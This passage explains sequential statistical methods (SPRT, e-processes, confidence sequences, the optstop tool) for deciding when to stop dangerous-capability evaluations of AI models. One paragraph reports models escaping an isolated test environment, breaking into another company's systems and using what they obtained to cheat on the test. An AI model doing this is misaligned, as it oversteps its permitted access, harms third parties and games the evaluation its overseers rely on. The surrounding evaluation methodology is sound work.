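The theorem also requires independent observations with the same distribution throughout. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Tze Leung Lai later extended a weaker form of the result to dependent and changing data. This weaker form holds in the limit of very small error probabilities, and the likelihood ratio has to be calculated from a model that includes the dependence, rather than by adding 2.303 and subtracting 0.00905.

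For example, runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.1 in the 30 hacking tasks from the discussion of clean runs. If the evaluator spreads 326 trials evenly over these tasks, a model with an average success rate of 1% has about an 11% chance of failing every trial, compared with 3.8% if the trials were independent. If it did fail them all, the score would still reach the lower boundary at trial 326, and the evaluator would clear the model on much weaker evidence than the boundary implies.

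Task order is another problem, though a fixed design largely avoids it by always running the full set. An evaluator who starts with the hardest tasks may clear the model before reaching the tasks it could do. Pilditch warns that the stopping decision may be invalid if the evaluator chooses tasks adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation. Evaluators can avoid both problems by drawing tasks at random for each trial and keeping the same version of the model throughout.

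### When the true rate lies between the two hypotheses

The theorem doesn't cover a model whose rate is 0.4%. At that rate, failures lower the score about as fast as successes raise it, so the score fluctuates until it crosses a boundary by chance. The test clears such a model 54% of the time and declares it dangerous 46% of the time. Neither answer counts as an error, but the result is close to a coin toss. Tests also run longest near this rate, with the average peaking at about 540 trials for a rate of around 0.33%.

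That peak is still below 628, so in this example the SPRT needs a smaller sample on average whatever the true rate. But Bartroff and Tartakovsky warn that when the true value lies between the two hypothesised ones, the average can be much larger than the fixed sample size. Novikov and Farkhshatov's calculations show where the SPRT loses its advantage. In one of their examples, each observation consists of three attempts, and the test decides between success rates of 5% and 8% per attempt. The intermediate rate is about 6.3%.

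| Each error limited to | Fixed design | SPRT average at 5% | SPRT average at 8% | SPRT average in between | Length that 1% of runs in between exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 241 | 127 | 110 | 192 | 748 |
| 1% | 481 | 215 | 186 | 467 | 1,826 |
| 0.1% | 847 | 329 | 285 | 1,053 | 4,124 |

As the permitted error rates shrink, the SPRT's advantage over the fixed design grows when either hypothesis is true but shrinks when the truth lies between them. Once the permitted error rates fall to somewhere between 1% and 0.5%, the SPRT's average sample size in that middle region exceeds the fixed design's. Nearly the same pattern appears for two other kinds of data. An evaluator who wants very small error rates and suspects that the model falls between the two hypotheses should therefore calculate the average sample size there before choosing the SPRT.

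Individual runs can be far longer than the average. In the running example, a quarter of evaluations of a model at 0.4% would still be undecided after 628 trials, and about 12% after 1,000. The test ends with probability one, but no fixed number of trials is certain to be enough. In *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, Stepanov and Novikov (2026) also found runs far longer than the average in a simulation with boundaries of plus and minus 2.944 and normally distributed observations. The test averaged 24 observations at either hypothesis and 42 midway between them, where the longest of 20,000 runs took 384.

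In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss proposed a different goal: minimizing the largest average number of trials over all possible true rates. According to *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026), the general solution proved hard to find, so researchers turned to special cases and approximations. Lorden's approximation, the 2-SPRT, introduces a third rate between the acceptable and dangerous rates. It rules out either of those rates when the results favor the intermediate rate over it strongly enough, and testing stops as soon as one is ruled out.

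A model midway between the two hypotheses soon produces evidence against one of them, so the test can't continue indefinitely. When Stepanov and Novikov set Lorden's test to have about the same error rates as the SPRT, it took an average of 37 observations at the midpoint, compared with 42 for the SPRT, and no run could exceed 79. At the two hypotheses, it averaged 27 observations, compared with 24 for the SPRT.

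For the running example, the natural intermediate rate is about 0.39%. With boundaries of 20, Lorden's test would need 489 trials to clear a model that never succeeds, compared with 332 for the conservative SPRT, but none of its runs could exceed about 1,100 trials. If the evaluator expects most models to fail every time, 157 extra trials for each of them is a lot of testing to guard against rare long runs. Capping the SPRT is the more common solution.

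### Where a saving of 40% comes from

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi built an SPRT to test claims that a dangerous capability is absent. They report that it gives the same guarantees as their fixed-sample test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The running example has a similar reduction of 34% at the acceptable rate.

The SPRT's saving varies from run to run and depends on the model being tested and the fixed plan used for comparison. For a threshold of 1%, a rule that keeps the chance of missing danger at or below 5% cannot clear a model that never succeeds in fewer than 299 trials. A sequential test therefore cannot improve on the fixed 299-trial plan for such a model, and the SPRT needs slightly more trials, 326. It can save 40% only against a fixed plan of at least 499 trials, and a plan of that size makes sense only if it tolerates some successes. An evaluator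 who would hold the model back after a single success gains nothing from the SPRT.

The saving also shrinks if trials run in parallel. An evaluator who launches 100 at a time and waits for each batch to finish will use 400 trials on a clean run, even though the first 326 were enough.

Sequential tests are also used in robotics, where researchers often have to reset the scene by hand and can run only 10 to 60 trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for deciding which of two robot controllers succeeds more often. It needed up to 40% fewer trials than other sequential tests. Because of that baseline, the figure can't be added to or checked against the one for dangerous capabilities. The savings were greatest when the two controllers were hardest to tell apart. If the evidence is still weak after all the planned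 trials, the test ends without a decision.

### Should a single success end the test?

Suppose the model retrieves the hidden file on trial 40. This proves that it has the capability, and Barnett and Thiergart treat such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. Under the SPRT, however, the score after that trial is only about 1.95, so testing continues. An evaluator might reasonably ask why more trials are needed once the model has shown the dangerous capability.

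Whether testing should stop at the first success depends on the claim that the evaluation has to support. If a developer claims that the model cannot break into the network, one genuine success refutes the claim, whatever later trials show. A single success is compatible with the claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model with an acceptable success rate of 0.1% will succeed once in a thousand trials on average, so a rule that fails a model at its first success would eventually fail every model whose rate is above zero.

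The rate also remains very uncertain after a first success. If that success comes on trial 40, a 90% interval for the rate runs from 0.13% to 7.4%, which includes rates close to acceptable and rates far above the danger threshold. The obvious estimate is one success in 40 trials, or 2.5%, but an evaluator who always stops at the first success and estimates the rate this way will overestimate it on average. For a true rate of 1%, the estimates average 4.7%, because runs that happen to succeed early produce very large estimates.

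Before counting a success, the evaluator should check how the model achieved it. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and gained internet access. They then compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A solution obtained by cheating does not show that the model can solve the task as set, but the escape proved that the models could break out of that environment and into another company's systems. Nobody needed to estimate a rate before acting on that evidence.

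After a model succeeds at a task, running the task again is a useful way to see whether the model can repeat the success, but the repeats should not count toward the running score. The evaluator chose the task because the model had succeeded at it, so counting the repeats would inflate the apparent success rate for the whole set.

Some harms are so severe that one success in many thousands of attempts would be too many. It is then right to stop at the first success, but lowering the danger threshold matters more. A 1% threshold is too high for such a harm, and a clean run of 326 trials would clear models that should not pass. With a dangerous rate of 0.01% and an acceptable rate of 0.001%, a clean run must last about 32,700 trials before the SPRT clears the model.

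Proving that a model can do a task also doesn't show how much the task matters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes several levels of test, each corresponding to a greater degree of danger. An evaluator could then stop testing at one level after a single success on an easy task and use the remaining trials at a harder level. The SPRT would be more useful at the higher levels, where the release decision depends on how often the model succeeds.

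## Checking results during the run without losing the error guarantee

An evaluator can check the SPRT after every trial because Wald designed its boundaries for constant checking. A fixed-budget test has one cutoff, set for one sample size, so its stated error rate no longer applies if the evaluator checks early or runs more trials after a disappointing result.

### Giving the model a second chance

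Suppose an evaluator is using the plan that clears a model after 299 trials with no success, but the model succeeds once. Suspecting a fluke, the evaluator extends the run to 473 trials and clears the model if it doesn't succeed again. Taken alone, one success in 473 trials is just as good a result as none in 299, since a model at the danger threshold of 1% has a 5.0% chance of succeeding at most once in 473 trials.

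A dangerous model now has two chances to pass. It still passes at the first look 5.0% of the time. It passes at the second look if it succeeds exactly once in the first 299 trials and never in the next 174, which has probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 = 2.6%. The total probability of passing a dangerous model is therefore about 7.6%. Adding a third look, which allows two successes in 628 trials, raises it to 9.3%.

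Checking more than once also raises the risk of a false alarm. For a model that succeeds at the acceptable rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one success in the first 51 trials is just under 5%, and so is the probability of at least two in the first 355. An evaluator who declares the capability present as soon as either happens will raise a false alarm 8.6% of the time.

The inflation gets much worse with more looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated trials comparing two groups with no real difference between them. Results were checked after every ten participants per group, and each trial stopped as soon as the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) fell below 0.05. By the tenth look, 19.5% of the simulated studies had reported a difference, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with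 anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

### Writing the rule down first

A developer with a launch date has a reason to extend a run after one success, but not after a run with no successes. The developer need not be dishonest, because there is nearly always a reasonable argument for a few more trials. But a reader who sees "one success in 473 trials" can't tell whether the evaluator planned 473 trials from the start.

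The usual remedy is to register the plan in a dated public record before testing begins. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, covers whether an evaluation's developers did this and whether their plan stated the scope, the intended claims, the types of task and the criteria for choosing tasks. For interim checks, the record would also have to state the number of trials, when the evaluator will check the results and the cutoff at each check.

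Registration seems to change what people report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which the first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of ordinary articles, but in only 44% of those that a journal had accepted based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. Extra data collection and journals' preference for positive findings are both possible causes of that gap.

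Registering a stopping rule in advance lets the evaluator calculate its error probability and correct the cutoffs, but registration alone does not reduce that probability. For example, the rule "299 trials, or else 473" has a 7.6% probability of missed danger even if the evaluator announces it a year ahead.

### Planned interim looks

Clinical trials have used group-sequential designs since the 1970s. These designs check results at a few planned looks, with stricter thresholds that keep the overall error rate at its target. In the running example, the evaluator could clear the model after 368 trials with no successes, or otherwise after 497 trials with one success. A model with a 1% success rate passes at the first look 2.5% of the time and only at the second another 2.5%, for a total of 5.0%.

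With the correction, a run with no successes takes 69 more trials than the 299-trial plan. But the chance of a false alarm for a model with a 0.1% success rate falls from 26% to 8.4%, because a single success is no longer enough to flag it.

Designs differ in how they divide the permitted error between looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict early on. With two looks, Patra and Jha give thresholds of about *p* < 0.005 halfway through and *p* < 0.048 at the end. The Pocock design applies the same critical value at every look. A design like Pocock's works better for clearing a model with rare successes. Reaching *p* < 0.005 against a success rate of 1% takes 528 trials without a success, so an early look that strict would come after the two-look plan above had finished.

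A group-sequential design guarantees its error rate only for the planned checks. If the evaluator adds another chance to clear the model at trial 420, that guarantee no longer holds.

### Betting against the dangerous rate

E-processes remove the need for a schedule. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to reject. Here the null is that the model's success rate is 1% or more, and the evaluator bets on 0.1%. After each trial, the money changes by the likelihood ratio from the SPRT, inverted because the bet is on the acceptable rate:

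- A failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 = 1.0091.
- A success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate the average is below 1, so the evaluator loses money in the long run. Zhou and colleagues audit AI systems with a likelihood ratio of this form and with a version that adjusts the bet as results come in.

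The error guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the null is true, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, when α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the money could reach 20 with a probability above 1/20, someone who stopped on reaching it would end with more on average than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse.

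At the 5% level the evaluator needs 20 units. Each trial in a clean run multiplies the money by 1.0091, so the total first passes 20 at trial 332. The conservative SPRT gives the same figure because, as Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, a likelihood-ratio e-process is Wald's test without the boundary for accepting the null.

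The evaluator can stop for any reason. If funding runs out after 250 clean trials, the money stands at 9.6, which is below the 20 needed to clear the model but is still valid evidence. Its reciprocal, 0.104, is a p-value that holds no matter how often the evaluator checked the results. Another team could continue from 9.6 a month later, with the same model and test conditions, and reach 20 after 82 more clean trials.

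The guarantee holds for any rate below 1% that the evaluator bets on, as long as the evaluator chooses the rate before the trials it applies to. The choice affects only how quickly the money grows.

| Rate bet on | Trials to reach 20 with no success | With one success | With three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | never | never |
| Half the money on 0%, half on 0.1% | 313 | 664 | 1,174 |
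| 0.1% | 332 | 587 | 1,098 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 1,011 |

The first row is the fixed 299-trial plan in another form, because an evaluator who bets everything on a rate of zero loses it all at the first success. Brannath and Fischer prove that the connection is general, and that clinical designs which allow mid-course changes are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values (the amounts of money in the game). Clinical designs are meant to use up the whole permitted error by the end, so the final bet pays either 20 or nothing. E-value tests usually leave the evaluator with an amount in between, so that testing can continue.

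Allowing checks during the run usually reduces statistical power. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the e-process kept false positives to about 2%, but by 200 participants per group it had detected a small, real difference in only 21% of studies. A test planned for exactly 200 would have detected it in 52%. The loss is smaller in the running example, which needs 332 clean trials instead of 299. Each failure adds less than 1% to the money, so the total can barely overshoot 20, and the test uses nearly all of the permitted error.

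Like the SPRT, an e-process doesn't correct for dependence between trials. After many failures on one task, even a dangerous model may have well under a 1% chance of succeeding on the next attempt at that task, so a bet on another failure becomes too easy to win.

### Confidence sequences and the price of a loose bound

A confidence sequence gives a range for the success rate after every trial, and with 95% probability *all* of those ranges contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop after any trial without losing this guarantee. One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a separate e-process against each candidate rate and drop a candidate once its e-process reaches 20.

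There are many other constructions, and for rare events the choice matters enormously. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality to decide whether a language model gives invalid answers to a question too often. After *n* samples, the upper bound is the observed rate plus

√( ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ) / (2*n*) ),

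where δ is the permitted error. With no successes and δ = 0.05, this bound first falls to 1% at about 32,300 trials, nearly a hundred times as many as the e-process needs for the same claim.

Most of that gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from repeated looks. The inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much random variation as a 50% success rate would produce. At a rate of 1%, the variance is about 25 times smaller. Even for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance, the Hoeffding bound needs 14,979 clean trials, while the exact calculation needs 299. Allowing for continuous checking then roughly doubles the Hoeffding number. Other Hoeffding-type sequences have different constants, but none comes close to 332. Before budgeting for a 1% threshold, an evaluator should check which bound an "anytime-valid" software package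 uses.

### Should the evaluator's plans matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians don't think these methods solve a real problem. Two evaluators could have identical records of 473 trials with one success, on trial 120. The first planned 473 trials from the start, while the second planned 299 and continued after seeing the success. By the reasoning above, the first evaluator's rule had a 5.0% chance of missing danger and the second's had a 7.6% chance. Yet the model did the same thing in both tests, and it is hard to see why the evaluator's intention should change what the model's behavior shows.

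The formal version of this argument is the stopping rule principle. The probability of a record is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of the outcomes, which is *p*(1 − *p*)^472 for a success rate *p*. The second is the probability that the evaluator would continue or stop at each point, given the outcomes so far. The second factor does not depend on *p*, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio between two values of *p*. The ratio for 1% against 0.1% is 0.14 in both cases, so either evaluator, starting from even odds, should assign a 12% probability to the dangerous rate of 1%.

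The cancellation requires that the decision to stop depend only on the recorded outcomes or on things unrelated to *p*, such as the budget. If the evaluator stops because the transcripts show the model getting close to the hidden file, the record of successes and failures leaves out some of the evidence.

When only two rates are possible, the Bayesian and error-rate approaches largely agree, as they did for the SPRT. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than the other, is then the likelihood ratio. Requiring a ratio of at least 20 to 1 in favor of the acceptable rate before clearing a model therefore also limits the chance of clearing a dangerous one to 5%. Neither evaluator could clear the model under that rule after one success in 473 trials, because the ratio is only about 7 to 1.

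The agreement breaks down when "dangerous" covers a range of rates. Suppose the evaluator treats every rate from 1% to 100% as equally likely if the model is dangerous. Most of those rates would produce a success almost immediately, so 17 clean trials are enough for a Bayes factor of 21 in favor of the acceptable rate. But a model at exactly 1% has an 84% chance of getting through 17 trials without a success, far above the 5% limit. The limit holds only as an average over the dangerous rates the evaluator thought possible.

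Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) explain in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that a Bayes factor has the e-value property when averaged over the prior, but that having it for every rate the null allows is a strictly stronger requirement. The example fails even at a fixed 17 trials, but optional stopping lets the evaluator exploit the weakness at the first opportunity.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the prior was poor. Putting all of the dangerous hypothesis's weight on 1%, the dangerous rate hardest to tell from an acceptable one, would restore the guarantee. But a regulator may not share the developer's prior. A guarantee that covers every dangerous rate doesn't require them to agree on one, which is an advantage when outsiders have to trust the release decision.

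Patra and Jha report that, with some widely used default priors, stopping on a Bayes factor can also fail to control false alarms. The guarantee holds when the null hypothesis is a single value and the prior doesn't depend on the sample size. In other cases, they recommend simulating the design's error rates, and a draft international guideline on adaptive clinical trials accepts Bayesian designs on the basis of such simulations. Evaluators could run them for Bayesian tools such as AISI's optstop, which Pilditch built to stop an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough.

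### Sequential methods for language models

Three methods from 2026 apply these ideas to benchmarks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pocock group-sequential design. The evaluator starts with 600 questions, adds 100 at a time and checks the results after each batch. They can stop when one model is clearly better, when two models are close enough to count as equal, when a score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when more data would add little.

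The sequential test was tried on stored results for 206 models that process both images and text, from a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. In 1,000 comparisons between pairs of leading models, it separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. The sequential test could use more questions than the fixed sample, however, and it usually continued to the full benchmark when the models were less than 1.2 points apart. For gaps above two points, it usually skipped at least 60% of the questions.

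The experiment most similar to a danger-threshold test stopped testing a model as soon as its score was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within two points. It used 30% of all the questions, compared with 50% without the threshold. But the design assumes that the test statistic is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for a capability that appears once in several hundred trials. It also requires the evaluator to decide in advance how many times to check the results.

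Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions the new one will get right, and choose questions that should narrow the interval quickly. They compare two kinds of e-process: a likelihood ratio built from the predictions, and a betting method based on an estimate of the average score. The likelihood ratio usually finished sooner when the predictions were perfect, but betting worked better when they were inaccurate.

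In their synthetic tests of 500 questions, no method of choosing questions was always best, and random selection was often competitive. This is encouraging for dangerous capability evaluations, where a new model may differ from its predecessors in the ability being tested.

*CELEUS* (2026) also selects questions from a fixed pool. It uses a small model to predict the larger model's result on every question. It then tests the larger model mainly where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and weights the corrections to allow for the uneven selection. Checking results during a run can break the error guarantee in practice, as the comparison with an earlier method, Cer-Eval, shows. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In a simulation with a nominal error rate of 5%, its interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, compared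 with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods.

The table gives the median number of questions each method needed to reach an interval five percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Standard e-process | CELEUS without the small model | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
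| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54–62% compared with the standard e-process, but more than half of that saving remains without the small model or the guided selection.

CELEUS depends on having pools this large, and most sets of dangerous tasks are far smaller. To generalize from the pool to the wider class of tasks, it widens the interval by a Hoeffding bound that depends on the size of the pool, not on how many questions the evaluator has tested. With the experiments' settings, the bound adds about 0.6 percentage points on each side for SST-2, but it would add 27 points for a suite of 30 hacking tasks. Reducing it to one point would take a pool of about 22,000 tasks. If the pool runs out before the interval is narrow enough, the method reports that it missed the target.

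All three methods stop the evaluation of one model or one pair of models at a time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) extends the approach to whole leaderboards, dropping models one by one while keeping a joint guarantee on all the rankings.

Arviv and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of every rule of this kind. The stopping point depends on the results, so it varies between runs and can make an evaluation harder to reproduce. In the running example, an evaluator who bets on 0.1% and tests a model whose true rate is 0.1% will clear it at trial 332 in 72% of evaluations, at trial 587 in another 18%, and later in the rest. Two honest teams can therefore publish different sample sizes and different observed success rates for the same model. If they also publish their bet, their target and the outcome of every trial in order, readers can recompute the results and see why each team stopped when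 it did.

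## Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator stop at any time, but the evaluator must still decide when the evidence is good enough. They can set a precision target, which ends testing when the interval around the estimated rate is narrower than a set width, or a decision target, which ends testing when the whole interval lies on one side of the danger threshold. For a rare capability, one target can require hundreds more trials than the other.

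### Two targets that stop at different times

Suppose the danger threshold is 1% and the target interval width is five percentage points. The evaluator uses 97% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, and starts from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely.

If the model fails all of its first *n* trials, the narrowest such interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.03^(1/(*n* + 1)). Its width falls below 0.05 at trial 68, so a test with the precision target stops there. But the interval still reaches almost to 5% and includes the danger threshold of 1%. A test with a decision target would continue to trial 348, where the upper end drops below 1%.

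Now suppose the model succeeds in five of its first ten trials. The interval runs from 21% to 79%, far above the threshold, so the test stops under a decision target. A precision target would require about 1,880 trials at this success rate, because results vary most when success and failure are equally likely.

A uniform prior makes the decision target too easy to meet on the dangerous side. It puts 99% of the probability above the threshold before testing starts, and one success on the first trial gives an interval from 17% to 100%. An evaluator who wants to act on a verdict that the success rate is above the threshold needs a more sceptical prior or one of the anytime-valid methods.

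Pilditch recommends precision targets when the goal is to describe how well a model performs a task, and rules based on weighing hypotheses when the goal is to confirm or reject a claim. His tool, optstop, which AISI released in August 2026, uses precision targets.

### How optstop works

The tool has separate width targets for items and groups. An item is one prompt or problem, which the model usually attempts several times. A group is a set of items that the evaluator wants to summarize together, typically one model on one benchmark. When an item meets its target, optstop skips the item's remaining repeats, and when a group meets its target, optstop skips everything left in the group.

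At the group level, optstop assumes that each item has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. Estimates for items with few runs are therefore informed by results from the other items. The group's estimate is the average of the item rates, and the default prior puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. Pilditch justifies repeated checks at this level with the stopping rule principle.

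The width rule stops a group when its credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than the target. The stabilization rule stops it when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its planned maximum.

With pass-or-fail scoring, item-level stopping needs many repeats. By Pilditch's formula, an item that the model always fails needs about 58 attempts before its interval is narrower than 0.05. Ten repeats per item are too few to meet that target, so any saving has to come from stopping the whole group.

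An evaluator could set a looser stopping rule for individual items, but it may miss rare successes. The *Early Stopping* documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, suggests skipping an item's remaining repeats after consistent successes or failures. If a model succeeds at an item 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. Stopping when the first three attempts fail raises the chance of recording the item as never solved to 73%.

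Pilditch therefore added a safeguard for low success rates. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 is effectively 0.01. The safeguard also makes the stabilization rule five times stricter.

### The test on nine settings

To test optstop, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the early and full results from the same run. Each evaluation had about 200 items with ten repeats, or 2,000 planned trials, and a width target of 0.05.

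| Scoring | Benchmarks and models | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH Level 5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPQA Diamond and MMLU with GPT-4o | 59–84% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three output lengths | 57–92% |
| Continuous score | The same benchmark, model and output lengths | 93–97% |

Averaged over the nine settings, optstop would have saved 81% of the trials. The pooled difference between full-run and early-stopped scores was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. Pilditch also replayed each evaluation with the items in 15 different orders. In all 90 replays with pass-or-fail or continuous scores, the interval at the early stop contained the full-run estimate.

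This is good evidence that early stopping rarely distorts ordinary benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence about rare capabilities. The closest setting to a dangerous capability test was MATH Level 5, where the model scored about 5%. That setting alone was inconclusive, because the full score could have been anywhere from 1.0 points lower to 2.5 points higher than the early score. The pooled analysis is conclusive only because it includes data from the other eight settings, six of which graded writing.

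Pilditch also treated a difference of up to two percentage points as negligible for pass-or-fail scores. That margin is reasonable for a model that scores 50%, but when the danger threshold is 1%, an early result of 0% would count as equivalent to a result of 1% on the full evaluation.

The savings also depend on the size of the original plan, as AISI acknowledges. On MATH Level 5, optstop would have stopped at trial 318. A suite of 30 hacking tasks with ten runs each has only 300 trials, so it would probably have finished before optstop could end it early. In a smaller test with 1,500 planned trials, tightening the target width from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the number of trials from 117 to 608.

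### A narrow interval can miss the true rate

A width target limits the size of the interval but doesn't guarantee that it contains the true rate. Pilditch checked this in a simulation with known success rates, using 20, 50 or 100 items with ten runs each. For average rates between 10% and 90%, intervals with a nominal 94% level contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Every simulated evaluation had a fixed size, so early stopping didn't cause the shortfall.

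Pilditch attributes the shortfall to limited data and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The second cause can account for nearly all of it. With these settings, half the variance in the simulated items' scores comes from differences in difficulty and half from chance across the ten runs. But optstop's interval describes the average over the items tested, so it allows only for that chance variation. As an interval for the wider class of items, it is about 30% too narrow, which cuts coverage from 94% to about 82%.

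As with clean runs, the interval needs widening only for claims beyond the tasks tested. The replays in different orders couldn't reveal the problem because the early and full results came from the same set of items. Other precision-based methods can have better coverage. In tests of *CELEUS* on real benchmarks, intervals missed their target less than 5% of the time when testing stopped at a width of 0.05.

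Coverage was worst at the extremes. When the true rate was exactly 0%, none of the simulated intervals contained it. The group model keeps every item's rate between about 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so its intervals can't include zero however many trials fail. The 0.25% limit is also above the running example's acceptable rate of 0.1%, so if the danger threshold were 0.1%, no amount of data could bring optstop's interval below it.

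### When the interval stops shrinking

Stabilization is meant for groups whose intervals would take too long to narrow to the target width. After each check, optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths (15 by default). It stops when the slope is close to zero and shows no sign of getting steeper. Arviv and colleagues tried a similar rule on their image-and-text benchmark. Stopping when the intervals had nearly levelled off used 44% fewer resources and lost only 0.13 points of precision, while stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points used 80% fewer.

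AISI explains the rule by saying that a stable interval means "the data has nothing more to tell us". That is too strong for a rare capability. When the curve is flat, more results of the same kind would add little, but a first success after many failed attempts would be very informative.

In a run with no successes, a uniform prior and a check every ten trials, the interval is narrowing by less than 0.001 per check by about trial 190, but it still extends to 1.8%. A model at the 1% danger threshold has a 15% chance of getting that far without a success. The default slope limit is a hundred times stricter than 0.001, which avoids such an early stop, but the rule then rarely applies. It would not have stopped any of the nine main evaluations. Pilditch tested the rule on synthetic data with the looser limit of 0.001 and success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. It saved 75% to 81% of trials whatever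 the width target, and the estimates stayed within 1.7 percentage points of those from the full sample. How the rule behaves with the default settings remains unknown.

### The near-zero problem

A run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, whether the model lacks the capability or has it and failed by chance. In the example with a width target of 0.05, an evaluation with no successes stops at trial 68. A model with a 1% success rate has a 50% chance of failing all 68.

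The interval at that point is not misleading, because it still includes 1%. But it would be a mistake to treat the end of testing as clearance, or to report only the observed rate of 0%.

optstop's safeguard makes the width target five times stricter, which extends a run with no successes to 348 trials and cuts the chance of missing the capability to 3%. With the default settings, a decision target for a 1% threshold happens to stop at the same point, since the interval starts at zero and its width equals its upper end. If the danger threshold were 0.1%, a model exactly at it would have a 71% chance of completing 348 trials without a success, and a decision target would require 3,504 trials without one.

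Whether the safeguard acts in time depends on which estimate triggers it. Pilditch describes the trigger only as "estimated performance". For single items, his formulas use the observed rate (successes divided by attempts). For a group, the estimate could be either the observed rate or the mean of the Bayesian posterior, and in this example the two give opposite results.

If optstop uses the observed rate, the estimate is 0% from the first failure, so the safeguard is already on at trial 68 and testing continues to trial 348. If it uses the posterior average, the estimate with a uniform prior is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, or 1.4% after 68. That is above the 1% trigger, so the safeguard stays off and the test stops. The average would not fall below 1% until trial 99, 31 trials too late. The exact numbers would differ under optstop's own prior, but that prior also pulls early estimates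 above zero.

A few successes can disable the safeguard under either reading. With two successes, the interval meets the ordinary width target at about trial 133, when the observed rate is 1.5% and the posterior average is 2.2%. Testing then stops with an interval from roughly 0.2% to 5%, which doesn't settle whether the capability is dangerous.

### How Pilditch tested the safeguard

The nine main evaluations never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic pass-or-fail data, with 200 items, ten repeats of each, and target success rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The data generated for the 1% target had an actual success rate of 0.65%.

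Without the safeguard, optstop stopped that run after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With a factor of five, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials but was little more accurate.

These results show that the safeguard can delay stopping substantially once it is on. But the experiment set the trigger at 10% instead of the default 1%. With the default trigger, optstop's estimate of 2.7% would have left the safeguard off at trial 120, and the run would have ended there. The experiment therefore supports the factor of five much better than the 1% trigger.

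A larger factor doesn't always produce a longer test, either. When the width target becomes unreachable, the stabilization rule ends the test instead, at a point that depends partly on random variation in the computation. At the 1% success rate, the number of trials rose steadily with the factor in only two of five synthetic datasets.

An evaluator can raise the trigger to 10%, which would turn on the safeguard in both the clean-run example and the two-success example. The test would then continue until the interval was narrower than 0.01. For a model with an observed rate near 1%, that takes about 1,870 trials and gives an interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.5%, which still contains the danger threshold.

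## Finding the setting in which a model performs best

The rules so far apply to a model tested in a single set-up, with one prompt and one set of tools. A low success rate may only reflect a poor set-up, so evaluators often try several, such as a plain instruction, a worked example and a package of hacking tools, to find the one in which the model performs best. Testing all of them thoroughly is expensive. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite a cost of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and about $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks.

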